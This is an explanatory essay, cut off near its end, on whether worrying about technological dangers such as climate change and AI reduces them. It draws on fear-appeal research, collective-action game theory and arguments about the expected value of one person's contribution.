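# Does Worrying About a Danger Reduce It? Individual and Collective Responses to Technological Risk

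## The claim, and the steps it depends on

Many of the dangers that people now fear most come from technology, such as nuclear weapons, climate change, engineered viruses and artificial intelligence (AI). People made these dangers and could in principle reduce them, so how bad each one turns out to be depends partly on how people respond. Psychologists study whether fear makes a person act. Economists and game theorists study whether people will contribute to a protection that others enjoy too, and philosophers ask what one person's small share in a large effort is worth. These questions all bear on the popular belief that if many people worry about a danger, somebody will deal with it, and that the dangers to fear are the ones nobody has noticed.

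The investor Ray Dalio, founder of the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates, turned the belief into a maxim. On his website of "principles", he advises people who are not worried to start worrying and tells those who are that they don't need to, because worrying about what can go wrong protects people and not worrying leaves them exposed. The wording appears to be his own, but the idea is far older. The biblical book of Proverbs says that the man who always fears is happy and that the hard-hearted man will fall into evil. In hebrewbible.app's *Midrash for Proverbs 28:14*, Rabbi Yochanan applies the verse to the fall of Jerusalem, which he blames on a quarrel over a banquet invitation. Other rabbis disliked the idea of constant fear. In the Talmudic stories in Sefaria's *The Emotions*, Rabbi Yishmael and Rav Hamnuna both say the verse applies only to matters of Torah, and Hamnuna asks a sighing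 man whether he wants to bring suffering on himself.

Dalio has broadened his claim over the years. In early 2020 he was telling people to worry about the coronavirus enough to stock up on what they would need in isolation. By late 2021 he was talking about debt, civil conflict and war between great powers, and had changed "you" to "we". If we worry, he told Meyer and Murray (2021) in *Ray Dalio sees at least 3 reasons to worry about the future*, "we can probably avert the bad outcomes". He told Lacina (2022), in *Ray Dalio*, that people around the world could prevent such harms if they worried and thought about them together, but admitted that history "does not produce many examples" of people overcoming situations of this kind. He sounded even less sure about AI and humanoid robots. According to Lichtenberg (2025), in *Ray Dalio calls for wealth ‘redistribution policy’ when AI and humanoid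 robots*, he wondered whether people could "rise above this" for the collective good or whether greed and the hunger for power would win.

That question contains the belief's other common form, the hope that parties who see the same danger will put avoiding it ahead of their own interests. The cartoonist Scott Adams proposed a similar idea as a law about slow-moving disasters, and Stefan Schubert coined "sleepwalk bias" for the habit of underestimating how much people will do to avoid a disaster they foresee. The 2026 calls to slow AI development reflect the same hope. Company employees made one in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and Amodei (2026), the head of the AI company Anthropic, made another in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) reported that rival executives supported Amodei's call. The editors of the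 magazine Asterisk did not share this hope. Their June 2023 editorial, *Why Worry?*, granted that politicians and chief executives might decide sensibly about AI, "but we don't want to count on it".

To test whether worrying about a danger reduces it, we need to know the counterfactual effect of the worry, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. A list of feared disasters that never came is not evidence by itself. Popik's *Worrying works! 90% of the things I worry about never happen* traces the idea behind the joke in its title to a 1997 South Dakota newspaper column, and the wording to a 1999 Atlanta paper. Popik adds that about the same percentage of things probably fails to happen when nobody worries.

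### Worry, perceived risk and action

Worry is repeated, unpleasant thinking about a possible future harm. *Psychometric Properties of the Climate Change Worry Scale* reproduces a fuller definition by the psychologist Thomas Borkovec and colleagues, who describe worry as a chain of negative thoughts and images, hard to control, by which a person tries to solve a problem whose outcome is uncertain and might be bad. Perceived risk is how likely and how severe a person believes the harm to be. *Who Takes Precautionary Action in the Face of the New H1N1 Influenza?* gives the usual formula, probability multiplied by severity. A person can judge the risk of a flood to be high without worrying about it, or worry about a plane crash while knowing that it is very unlikely.

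It is unclear how closely worry and perceived risk are related. Sjöberg (1998), in *Worry and Risk Perception*, found only a weak correlation between them, even when the worry question and the risk rating concerned the same hazard. *Determinants of priority for risk reduction*, a survey of 122 members of the Society for Risk Analysis and 150 laypeople, found a closer tie. Judgments of probability largely explained how much people worried, and worry largely explained how much they wanted somebody to act. A study of Taiwanese residents during the pandemic, *Why Do We Not Wear Masks Anymore during the COVID-19 Wave?*, also linked the two. People who thought the disease more severe intended to take more precautions, but only because they worried more. If that is right, judging a danger to be serious may do little to make people act unless it also worries them.

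People can want action, or intend to act, without acting, and they often act without worrying. Solymosi, Jackson and colleagues (2021), in *Functional and dysfunctional fear of COVID-19*, surveyed 1,100 people in ten British cities in May 2020. They found that 64 per cent had worried in the previous three weeks about catching the virus, while 91 per cent took precautions, so at least 27 per cent took precautions without having worried. Lockdown rules were in force, and the worried and the unworried did not differ in how well they complied. Law and habit can lead people to take precautions without fear, so the number of people who worry is a poor guide to the number who will act.

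Dalio's advice also assumes that a person can decide to worry. The political theorist Corey Robin (2018), in *Everything is in the hands of heaven except the fear of heaven*, notes that people usually think of fear as automatic, but according to the Talmudic line in his title, it is the one thing a person can control. Experiments support a modest version of the Talmud's view. *A cognitive model of pathological worry* describes studies in which people without anxiety problems watched distressing films. Those then told to worry had more intrusive thoughts about the film later than those told to form mental images. People can evidently start worrying on request, but stopping is harder, at least for some. *Engaging in imagery versus verbal processing of worry* reports that habitual worriers who worried on instruction had more unwanted negative thoughts during a later task than other people did.

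So a person can decide where to direct her attention. She can read about a danger or spend an hour asking what could go wrong. The unpleasant feeling may or may not follow, and she cannot simply choose to believe that a harm is likely. Dalio's own explanation fits this reading. He tells people to identify the unacceptably bad outcome and do whatever is needed to rule it out. This is closer to planning than to worrying, and a calm person could do it just as well.

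### The four steps

For worry to make a danger smaller, four things have to go right:

1. Worry leads people to act.
2. The action affects the danger.
3. Enough people or organisations act.
4. The total response lowers the danger once its side effects are counted.

An invented example shows how the steps combine. A town of 1,000 households can expect $1,000,000 of flood damage a year, and each household that clears its drain prevents $800 of it. Nine in ten households worry about floods, and nine in ten of those clear their drains, so 810 households prevent $648,000 of damage. However, they tip the rubbish into the river, which causes damage equal to a tenth of that benefit, or $64,800. The net reduction in damage is $583,200, or about 58 per cent.

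If only one worried household in ten acts and the other numbers stay the same, the town gets 90 clear drains and a net gain of $64,800, or about 6 per cent of the possible $1 million. Even if every household worried, the rubbish did no harm and each clear drain prevented $1,000 of damage, the gain would be only $100,000, because a step that works at 10 per cent limits the total gain to 10 per cent of what is possible. Spreading more worry through this town would be almost useless, because worried people there lack a reason to clear their drains.

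A failure at the fourth step can leave the town worse off than if nobody had acted. Suppose the rubbish jams under a bridge and causes harm equal to 120 per cent of the benefit. The town then has a net loss of $129,600 if 810 households act, and $160,000 if all 1,000 do. When the last step does more harm than good, every improvement in the first three steps increases the loss.

### Private and shared dangers

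A person who fills a cupboard in case of quarantine faces a private danger. The precaution protects whoever takes it, so the third step isn't needed unless so many people stock up that the shops run empty. The size of a shared danger depends on what many people or organisations do, and the danger falls on all of them. Dalio's maxim is most plausible for a private danger, like running short in quarantine. When he extended it to wars and debt crises, the third step became necessary again, because one person's worry, however sensible, doesn't settle the outcome of a shared danger.

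How many people have to act depends on how their efforts combine. Economists had usually assumed that efforts add up. Jack Hirshleifer (1983) added two other cases in *From weakest-link to best-shot*. Here x₁, x₂ and so on stand for what each person contributes, and X stands for the protection that everyone gets.

In the first case, X is the sum of the contributions. When households save water in a drought, for example, the reservoir keeps the total they save. Power companies cutting their carbon dioxide emissions are a technological example.

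In the second, X is the smallest contribution, so any one member of the group can keep the total low, however much the others contribute. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1985), a short correction to the first paper, gives this as X = min xᵢ. In a block of flats with a shared front door, the resident who props it open sets the level of security for everyone. Similarly, among laboratories that store a dangerous virus, one leak from the least careful can start an epidemic.

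In the third, X is the largest contribution. When neighbours see smoke, one call to the fire brigade is enough, and a tenth adds nothing. Likewise, only one research team needs to find a vaccine that works.

Suppose three parties contribute 2, 5 and 8 units of effort. Protection is then 15 under the sum rule, 2 under the weakest-effort rule and 8 under the best-effort rule. If a frightening news report moves the middle party from 5 to 6, protection rises to 16 under the sum rule but doesn't change under the other two. To increase protection, worry has to move the lowest contributor under the weakest-effort rule and the highest contributor under the best-effort rule. Opinion polls report average worry, which doesn't show whether those parties are worried.

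### Free riding, the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

Free riding means leaving others to pay for a protection from which one benefits anyway. Say four neighbours share a flood wall. Each can put in $10 or nothing, and every $10 raises the wall by an amount worth $4 to each of the four, whether they paid or not. One of them, Ann, faces these net gains:

| Other neighbours who pay | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
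|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann pays | −$6 | −$2 | $2 | $6 |
| Ann does not pay | $0 | $4 | $8 | $12 |

Ann is $6 better off if she keeps her money, whatever the others do. If all four reason this way, they build no wall, though each would have been $6 ahead if all had paid. Worry helps only if Ann fears floods so much that her own share of the extra height is worth more than $10 to her, instead of $4.

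Real people free ride far less than this reasoning predicts. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, proposed that one explanation is how efforts combine, and tested it in experiments where players moved in turn. As they expected, free riding was least under the weakest-effort rule and greatest under the best-effort rule. When only the smallest effort counts, anyone who slacks reduces her own protection too, and others cannot make up for it. When only the largest counts, one good effort makes the rest superfluous, so everyone has a reason to wait for somebody else.

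The prisoner's dilemma reduces the neighbours' problem to two parties. Each does better by not cooperating whatever the other does, though both would be better off cooperating. Take two rival companies with a new product, each of which can test it for another year or rush it to market. In each cell the first number is the payoff to company A and the second the payoff to company B:

| | B tests | B rushes |
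|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A rushes** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Company B tests, Company A gets 4 by rushing and 3 by testing. If B rushes, A gets 1 by rushing and 0 by testing. A therefore rushes, B does the same, and each gets 1 when both could have had 3 by testing.

Suppose both companies now come to fear an accident that would discredit the whole industry, whoever caused it. They reckon the expected cost at 2 points to each of them as soon as either one rushes. Taking 2 from every payoff except those where both test gives a different game:

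| | B tests | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
| **A rushes** | 2, −2 | −1, −1 |

If B tests, A now prefers to test as well, for a payoff of 3 rather than 2. If B rushes, A still prefers to rush, for a payoff of −1 rather than −2. This is an assurance game, in which each party prefers to cooperate if and only if it expects the other to. With these numbers, A should test when it thinks B is more than 50 per cent likely to test.

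Fear of an accident made testing together better for A than rushing alone, but only because the expected loss from an accident was more than 1 point. The fear gives A no reason to test if B is going to rush, because A then bears the risk of an accident either way. That would change only if a second rushed product added more than 1 point to the expected loss.

The weakest-effort rule can produce the same situation among many parties. Any effort beyond that of the least careful party is wasted, so no party wants to be the only careful one, but each would match a higher standard if it were sure all the others would too.

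## When worry makes a person act

In the town with the blocked drains, almost everything depended on how many worried households cleared one. Psychologists have studied this step from worry to action since the 1950s, mostly through fear appeals, messages that describe a danger and urge people to do something about it. Some early researchers expected people to do more as they became more frightened. Others thought that very frightened people would stop listening.

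### Two appraisals

The psychologist Ronald Rogers proposed protection motivation theory in 1975 and revised it in 1983. In this theory, a person who hears of a danger first appraises the threat, weighing how bad the harm would be and how likely it is to happen to her against whatever she enjoys about carrying on as before. She then appraises her ability to cope, which depends on her belief that the recommended action works (response efficacy), her belief that she can carry it out (self-efficacy), and the money or effort it would take. She decides to protect herself only if the threat looks serious and the remedy looks useful and manageable. A smoker may be sure that cigarettes will kill him and that quitting would save him, and still not try because three failed attempts have made him doubt that he can quit.

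A perfectly calm person could go through all of this. The communication researcher Kim Witte wanted to give fear itself a larger role. Witte (1992), in *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals*, built on Howard Leventhal's earlier distinction between controlling a danger and controlling one's fear of it. Her extended parallel process model runs as follows:

1. A person judges how severe the threat is and how exposed she is to it. If it seems trivial or remote, she ignores the message.
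2. If it seems serious, she becomes afraid, and the fear makes her ask whether she can do anything about it.
3. If she thinks she can, she acts against the danger.
4. If she thinks she can't, she acts against the fear. She avoids the subject, or decides that the warning is exaggerated.

*Threat appeals reduce impulsive decision making associated with texting while driving* applies the model to drivers. Drivers who believe they can leave their phones alone stop texting, but those who don't believe this may persuade themselves that they text safely, which relieves their fear without reducing the risk of a crash.

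In Witte's model, the more frightened a person is and the less she thinks she can do, the harder she tries not to think about the danger. If the model is right, alarming people about a danger they feel helpless against could leave them less prepared.

### How much an alarm changes

Researchers have pooled hundreds of experiments on these ideas in meta-analyses, which average the results of many studies and give more weight to the more precise ones. They usually report an effect as d, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.3 means that the average person who received the message scores higher than about 62 per cent of those who did not.

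Sheeran, Harris and Epton (2014), in *Does heightening risk appraisals change people's intentions and behavior?*, looked only at experiments that had succeeded in making people take a risk more seriously. They counted feelings about the risk as well as judgments of its likelihood and severity. The average effects were:

| What the experimenters raised | Effect on intention (d) | Effect on behaviour (d) |
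|---|---|---|
| Risk appraisal, across all experiments | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Risk appraisal and both kinds of efficacy | 0.98 | 0.45 |

Overall, the effect on behaviour was about a quarter smaller than the effect on intention. Where efficacy also rose, the effect on behaviour was less than half the effect on intention. The comparison is rough because 217 tests measured intention and only 93 measured behaviour, but campaigners who judge their success by what people say they will do are likely to overestimate it.

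Suppose that 30 people in 100 would take some precaution without any warning. Meta-analysts convert an odds ratio to d by dividing its logarithm by 1.81. By that conversion, an effect of 0.23 raises the number who act to about 39, and an effect of 0.45 raises it to about 49. So making people take a risk more seriously causes some of them to act, but in this example most of those who act would have done so anyway, and at least half of the group still do nothing.

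Real warnings may achieve less, because they can fail to change how people see the risk, and Sheeran and colleagues left out experiments where that happened. *Do interventions containing risk messages increase risk appraisal*, a 2018 review of research on vaccination, found that risk messages raised people's appraisal of the risk by a d of only 0.16 across 29 interventions. The average effect on their intention to get vaccinated was 0.14, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

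*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) covered a larger collection of fear appeals, with 248 samples and 27,372 people. Compared with a milder message or none, fear appeals changed a mixture of attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. Only 71 of the samples included a measure of fear. In those, the messages raised fear by one standard deviation, so a large rise in fear seems to go with a much smaller change in what people think and do.

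In the 21 samples that allowed a comparison, very frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones (d = −0.05, with a wide margin of error). The type of action mattered more. Appeals to do something once, such as getting vaccinated, had an effect of 0.43, compared with 0.21 for appeals to do something repeatedly, such as exercising. Fear appeals may therefore work less well for dangers that call for years of effort.

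### Does alarm without a remedy backfire?

Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals did not reliably make things worse under any of the conditions they examined. Messages that assured people that the remedy worked, or that they could carry it out, had an effect size of 0.43. Messages without that assurance had a smaller but still positive effect size of 0.21.

In *Threatening communication* (2013), Peters, Ruiter and Kok accepted only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and then measured what people did. They found six. In these, threat and efficacy each changed behaviour only when the other was high (d = 0.31 for threat, d = 0.71 for efficacy). They advised against threatening messages unless a pilot study had shown that the campaign also raised efficacy.

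The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Tannenbaum and colleagues recorded whether a message contained an assurance, not whether its readers felt helpless. Most people who see a warning about tooth decay already know that brushing works and that they can do it, so they don't need the assurance. Peters and colleagues analyzed experiments that deliberately raised or lowered people's sense of efficacy, which is a better test of the theory, but they had only six studies. The evidence supports the milder claim that alarm works better when people see a remedy. There is little support for the fear that alarm without a remedy usually backfires, though the evidence doesn't rule that out for people who feel truly helpless.

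It is also unclear which kind of efficacy matters. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, separated response efficacy (whether the recommended action works) from self-efficacy (whether people can carry it out) in 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants. Fear appeals had an effect of 0.35 on intentions and behaviour when people were told that the action works, and 0.18 when they were told nothing about whether it works. Telling people that they were capable of the action made no difference (0.29 when they were told, 0.31 when they were not). Messages that cast doubt on whether the action works did not, on average, make people do the opposite.

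These are mostly comparisons between different studies, which also differ in other ways. Bigsby and Albarracín found only one experiment that varied the two kinds of efficacy separately, a 1987 study of women and exercise. Its results, listed by Tannenbaum and colleagues, fit neither theory. The threat had its largest effect, 1.42, on women who received no assurance, and almost no effect on those who were told only that they were capable of exercising. With 40 women in each comparison, this may be little more than noise. But it is a reason not to rely heavily on any single experiment, or on the handful (seven, by Bigsby and Albarracín's count) in which Sheeran and colleagues found the very large effect of 0.98.

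### Worry about the climate

Nearly all of this research concerns private dangers, mostly to health. Health campaigners can truthfully tell a smoker that quitting will lower his own risk of cancer, but it would be false to tell a driver that giving up her car will noticeably cool the planet. For a shared danger, the more useful belief is collective efficacy, the belief that a group can do what is needed and that its action will work.

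If response efficacy matters as much as Bigsby and Albarracín found, fear appeals should work less well for shared dangers, and that is what their data show. The 11 comparisons on environmental and social topics had an average effect of 0.06, compared with 0.55 for cancer. By the same conversion as before, an effect of 0.06 would raise the number who act from 30 in 100 to 32. Tannenbaum and colleagues found a larger effect, 0.24, for the same kind of topic, but they counted changes in attitude, which Bigsby and Albarracín left out. Both averages are based on few studies.

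Surveys give a more hopeful picture. In *When worry about climate change leads to climate action*, Bouman, Verschoor and colleagues (2020) analysed answers from 44,387 people in 23 countries, most of them European. People who worried more about climate change also reported saving more energy and were more supportive of climate policies, such as taxes on fossil fuels. Worried people tended to feel personally responsible for helping, and those who felt this did more, which accounted for part of the link. The survey questioned each person only once, so it cannot show whether worry led people to save energy or whether people who care about nature both worry more and save more energy.

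An experiment can separate these possibilities. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested 11 messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One message described the consequences of climate change in the gloomy style of much news coverage. It raised people's willingness to share climate information on social media by about 12 per cent, more than any of the others. Participants could also do a tedious number-checking task, in which each page they finished paid for planting a real tree. None of the 11 got people to plant more trees, and several, including the gloomy message, led them to plant fewer.

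Tiredness may explain part of that drop, since people had spent time on the message before they reached the task. Even so, the alarm prompted plenty of posting, which takes little effort, but not the more demanding response. Anyone judging the public's reaction by those posts would have thought the message a great success.

In *A megastudy of behavioral interventions to catalyze public, political, and financial climate advocacy*, Goldwert, Patel and colleagues (2025) studied actions meant to influence others, rather than actions a person takes alone, such as sharing information or planting trees. They tested 17 interventions on about 31,000 Americans. The most consistently effective one told people that acting together works and that taking part feels good, and it raised advocacy by up to 10 percentage points. The psychological models would predict this result for a shared danger. People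 who already know that climate change is a serious problem may need a reason to think that joining in will help more than they need another warning.

### Which AI dangers move people

There is much less research on AI. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) examines why years of warnings that AI could wipe out humanity had not produced a mass movement. Its evidence indicates that people can be concerned about a danger without making it a high priority. In polls the paper cites, around 60 per cent of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. But when people in five countries ranked public problems in the paper's own survey in June 2025, AI came well below war, climate change and unemployment.

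A survey in October 2025 tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or something comparable. In each of 15 questions, the 1,063 American respondents saw four messages picked at random and chose the most and least compelling. Because they had to choose, they couldn't give every message high marks, as people can on a rating scale.

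Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk scored lowest. They came last or second to last in most population groups and did best among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked them fourth of six.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations: people avoid reminders of death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives. The first is doubtful. It rests on terror management theory, which holds that people defend themselves psychologically against the thought of dying. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested three predictions about fear appeals that mention death, all of which others had drawn from that theory, and their data supported none of them.

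Another possible explanation comes from Rogers and Witte's models, and the message test cannot rule it out. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves report that most people consider an AI catastrophe unlikely, so many people would dismiss it at the first appraisal. Those who take it seriously may not know what they could do about it. By contrast, a parent can easily imagine both a child becoming attached to a chatbot and a rule to prevent it.

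The test also does not show whether any of the messages would make people act. People chose between messages, and the researchers did not observe whether they then signed a petition or rang a politician. The scores are relative, so the message in last place might still move many people. There was no control group, so the effect of the 18 messages compared with seeing none is unknown. The researchers also work for organisations that want to mobilise the public on AI, though they had little obvious reason to prefer one theme over another.

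Their focus groups point to a further difficulty with the winning theme. Participants cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely connected the threat with politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their own position. A person who hears that AI threatens her job and signs up for an accounting course has responded to the warning, perhaps sensibly, but she has not reduced the danger to anyone else. It is therefore unclear how much a campaign about jobs would help reduce the risk of extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that concern about everyday harms will create demand for regulation that also covers catastrophic ones, but their experiment did not test this.

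### The belief that worrying wards off harm

Some people think worrying protects them even when it leads to no action. Borkovec and Roemer (1995), in *Perceived functions of worry among generalized anxiety disorder subjects*, asked students about possible reasons for worrying, including motivating oneself, preparing for the worst and a superstitious feeling that worrying makes the bad event less likely. Students with symptoms of generalised anxiety disorder, a condition marked by constant and uncontrollable worry, differed from the others mainly in saying that worry distracted them from more upsetting subjects.

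*Positive beliefs about worry* (Hebert, Dugas and colleagues, 2014) evaluates a questionnaire that measures five of these beliefs: that worry helps solve problems, that it motivates, that it makes bad news easier to bear, that it prevents bad outcomes, and that it shows a caring character. People who agree more strongly tend to worry more. The experiments on risk appraisal show that the belief that worry motivates is partly true, but worry can prevent a bad outcome only if it leads the worrier to act.

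Such a belief survives partly because most worries don't come true. In *Exposing Worry's Deceit*, LaFreniere and Newman (2020) had 29 people with generalised anxiety disorder write down their worries for ten days, then tracked for a month whether those worries came true. On average, 91.4 per cent did not, and the most common result for an individual was that none did. The exercise was part of a treatment, and the people with the highest share of worries that didn't come true improved the most.

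Without a written record, a person can draw the opposite lesson from the same experience. A woman worries whenever her son drives home at night, he arrives safely, and she feels relief. After a hundred such nights, she has seen safety follow worry every time, and the relief has rewarded her worrying. If he does have an accident one night, she can tell herself that she should have worried more, so neither outcome counts against her belief that worrying keeps him safe.

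She cannot compare these nights with nights on which she did not worry. Suppose that 10 of her 100 worries come true. Each feared event may have had a 10 per cent chance of happening, with the worry making no difference, or a 20 per cent chance that the worry halved. She would expect 90 quiet outcomes in either case, so counting more of them would not show her which explanation is right. To find out, she would have to go without worrying about some comparable events and see whether those happened more often.

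LaFreniere and Newman had no such comparison either, so worry may have prevented a few of the harms in their study by leading people to take precautions. Their results are also little evidence about rare disasters, because they studied everyday worries that are resolved within a month. A person's fears about an exam or a medical test can be unfounded without this making nuclear war any less likely.

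### Worrying about what one cannot control

If worry is useful only when it leads to action, it seems pointless to worry about a danger one can do nothing about. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety at OpenAI, advised against such worry in *You will be OK*, written for young readers of the forum LessWrong around the start of 2026. He calls the probability of a catastrophe beyond one's control X. He thinks that individuals should concentrate on the remaining 1−X, as most Americans and Russians did during the Cold War, and that companies and governments should worry about X. For dangers a person can partly control, such as road accidents, he recommends taking sensible precautions and then no longer thinking about the danger.

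The argument is sound if X is fixed. Suppose a person values a good future at 100 points and a catastrophe at 0, and X, the chance of catastrophe, is 10 per cent. Her expected value is then 90 points. Suppose also that dwelling on the danger spoils her life a little, so that a good future is worth 99 points. If dwelling changes nothing else, her expected value falls to 89.1 points. This is a fall of 1 per cent, and it would be 1 per cent for any X below 100 per cent.

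But it matters a great deal whether X is fixed. If her worry leads to work that lowers X, she is better off once X falls from 10 per cent to below about 9.1 per cent. Hardly anyone can achieve that alone, though a much smaller reduction is enough if she also counts other people's lives. Preparation can also help when X cannot change. If the same sacrifice of one point made the catastrophe more bearable, worth 20 points instead of 0, her expectation would rise to 91.1.

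Several readers replied to Barak along these lines. One pointed out that people routinely guard against harms that are far less than 50 per cent likely, and avoid smoking although most smokers don't die of lung cancer. This reader thought the big question was whether one can reasonably affect the outcome. Another objected to the comparison with nuclear war, arguing that simple precautions would have greatly improved people's chances of surviving one, but that governments had neglected them partly because people assumed that either there would be no war or everyone would die. A third doubted that American supply chains would hold up well enough for such precautions to help that much. Barak answered that perhaps the United States should have built the fallout shelters whose funding it cut in the 1970s, and perhaps people should have campaigned for them, but that it would still have been wise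 not to live in fear.

Barak's answer narrows the disagreement considerably. He says that even people whose job is to reduce the danger should not spend all their time worrying, partly because they would do the job less well. He does not tell people to stop trying to reduce it. One commenter, who thought advanced AI would more likely than not kill everyone, agreed that feeling the danger deeply got in the way of useful work. Neither offered evidence beyond personal experience, but their view is at least consistent with the experiments on fear appeals, in which moderate fear did as much as intense fear.

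Knowing what one controls is harder. According to Rogers and Witte, people who feel helpless are less likely to act. A person who never looks into a danger is also unlikely to discover what could be done about it. So a reader who takes Barak's advice too early may conclude that a danger is beyond her control only because she has stopped thinking about it. She could instead spend a few hours finding out what people in her position have managed to change, then decide whether the matter deserves more of her time.

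## What one person's act changes when a danger is shared

A person who knows what could be done about a danger may still hesitate if a million other people could do it too. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that she is right to hesitate if she considers only her own interests. In a large group, he wrote, "rational, self-interested individuals will not act to achieve their common or group interests" unless somebody coerces them or gives them some other special reason to. Many political thinkers had assumed that people who share an interest will organise to promote it. According to Ostrom, in *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norms*, Olson's claim soon became known as the zero contribution thesis.

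Worry is less likely to lead someone to pay for shared protection when the group is large. When Ann shared the flood wall with three neighbours, each $10 spent on it bought $16 of protection, and her share was $4. She would pay only if fear made safety two and a half times as valuable to her. A town of 1,000 people would need a much longer wall. If $10 still bought $16 of protection in all, Ann's share would be 1.6 cents, and she would pay only if fear made safety 625 times as valuable to her, which is more than any ordinary amount of worry will do.

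Olson allowed for exceptions in his encyclopedia entry *collective action* (2008). He noted that small groups can reward or penalise individual members, and that this often leads to the "exploitation of the great by the small". A shipping company that owns half the harbour may build the wall by itself while the fishermen pay nothing. *The Free Rider Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, similarly notes that a subgroup of a few members may gain from a protection even if only they pay for it. A large group can even be an advantage when a protection works just as well however many people share it. A flood forecast serves 1,000 people as well as it serves four, and a group of 1,000 is more likely to include somebody who would pay for all of it.

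### A small chance of a large benefit

Olson's reasoning is about people who count only their own gains. For someone who also cares about the other 999, a larger group reduces any influence she has on the outcome, but it also means the outcome affects more people she cares about.

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, calculated the expected benefit of one vote in an American presidential election. He put the chance that a vote in a large, closely contested state would decide the result at about one in a hundred million. Multiplying that chance by the roughly two hundred million Americans at the time gives two, so the expected benefit of a vote is twice the average benefit per American of having the better candidate win. A vote that costs the voter and others the equivalent of $10 in time and trouble is therefore worth casting if the better candidate would benefit the average American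 by more than $5.

Parfit argued that we can usually ignore a tiny chance, but not when a great many people would suffer or when people will take the chance a great many times. Many people feel that a chance of one in a hundred million is too small to bother about, and he answered them with the example of nuclear engineers who ignore any chance of one in a million or less. If each of the many components in many reactors has a one-in-a-million chance each day of failing in a way that causes a catastrophe, one will soon do so.

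Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, applied the same reasoning to shopping. A butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. Most purchases have no effect on how many chickens the farm raises, but every twenty-fifth one triggers an order for 25 more. A customer who doesn't know the current count has one chance in 25 of causing 25 chickens to be raised, which comes to one chicken on average. If the chicken's suffering outweighs her pleasure in eating it, she shouldn't buy it. The real supply chain has further stages with larger batches, but Kagan thought the larger orders would still roughly make up for the smaller chance of triggering one.

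### A million other people

Both arguments depend heavily on the chance that an act is pivotal, meaning that the collective outcome would have been different without it. People have reached very different estimates of that chance, and a simple case shows how.

Suppose that a government will close a dangerous chemical plant if more than 500,000 people in a region sign a petition. Maria hasn't decided whether to sign. One million others could, and her signature is pivotal only if exactly 500,000 of them do. If each signs independently with probability p, the chance of this is

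C(1,000,000, 500,000) × p^500,000 × (1 − p)^500,000,

where the first term is the number of ways to pick 500,000 signers from a million people. The result depends on what Maria believes about p:

| What Maria believes about p | Chance that she is pivotal |
|---|---|
| Exactly 0.5 | About 1 in 1,250 |
| Exactly 0.51 | About 1 in 10^90 |
| Anywhere from 0 to 1, all equally likely | 1 in 1,000,001 |
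| Anywhere from 0.46 to 0.56, all equally likely | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Anywhere from 0.505 to 0.515, all equally likely | About 1 in 10^27 |

If p is exactly 0.51, no benefit from closing the plant could make signing worthwhile. When people act independently, random variations in their choices largely cancel out, so Maria should expect 510,000 signatures, with a standard deviation of only 500. The tie she needs is 10,000 signatures, or 20 standard deviations, below the expected total. *Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention* (2024) gives the general rule that the chance of being pivotal shrinks exponentially with the number of people if one side has a fixed lead, however small, but only in proportion to one over the square root of that number if the sides are exactly level.

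But Maria can't know p that precisely. A frightening news story, a rainy week or a popular singer's endorsement would move many people at once, and these shared influences don't cancel out. If p could be anything from 0 to 1, every total from none to a million is equally likely. Only one of those totals makes her pivotal, so her chance is one in 1,000,001. The website Understanding Uncertainty derives the same result, 1/(N + 1), for a vote among N people. Her chance depends on how likely she thinks it is that p is very close to the threshold of 0.5. If she can narrow p down to between 0.46 and 0.56, there are fewer plausible totals and each is likelier, so her chance rises to about one in 100,000. It collapses again in the table's last row because the range no longer includes 0.5.

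The two calculations have been at the centre of a long argument about voting. The philosopher Jason Brennan used the first kind in an example described in *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome* (Barnett 2020). In it, 122 million people each have a 50.5 per cent chance of voting for a candidate whose victory is worth $33 billion to the country. The expected value of one vote for her is $4.77 × 10^−2650. If each person's chance is exactly 50 per cent, it is over a million dollars. A model whose result changes this much over half a percentage point is a bad guide to action. It also puts the chance that the trailing candidate wins or ties below 1 in 10^2652, which is equally absurd because candidates slightly behind in the polls win quite often.

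Barnett made two assumptions rather than choosing a particular model. He assumed that the favourite is at least as likely to get exactly half the vote as any smaller share, and that if she fails to win a majority, she has at least an even chance of finishing within ten percentage points of her opponent. One vote's chance of being decisive is then at least 10u/N, where u is the underdog's chance of winning and N is the number of citizens. In *Casting the Decisive Vote*, Ord independently found a weaker limit, 2u/N, assuming only that the probabilities of the possible vote shares have a single peak. If the petition has one chance in ten of falling short when most people expect it to succeed, Maria's signature has at least a one in five million chance of mattering by Ord's rule, and about one in a million by Barnett's. Ord also cited a real case against Brennan's figures. In 1985, a single vote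 decided control of the upper house in the Australian state of Victoria, which had about 2.5 million voters.

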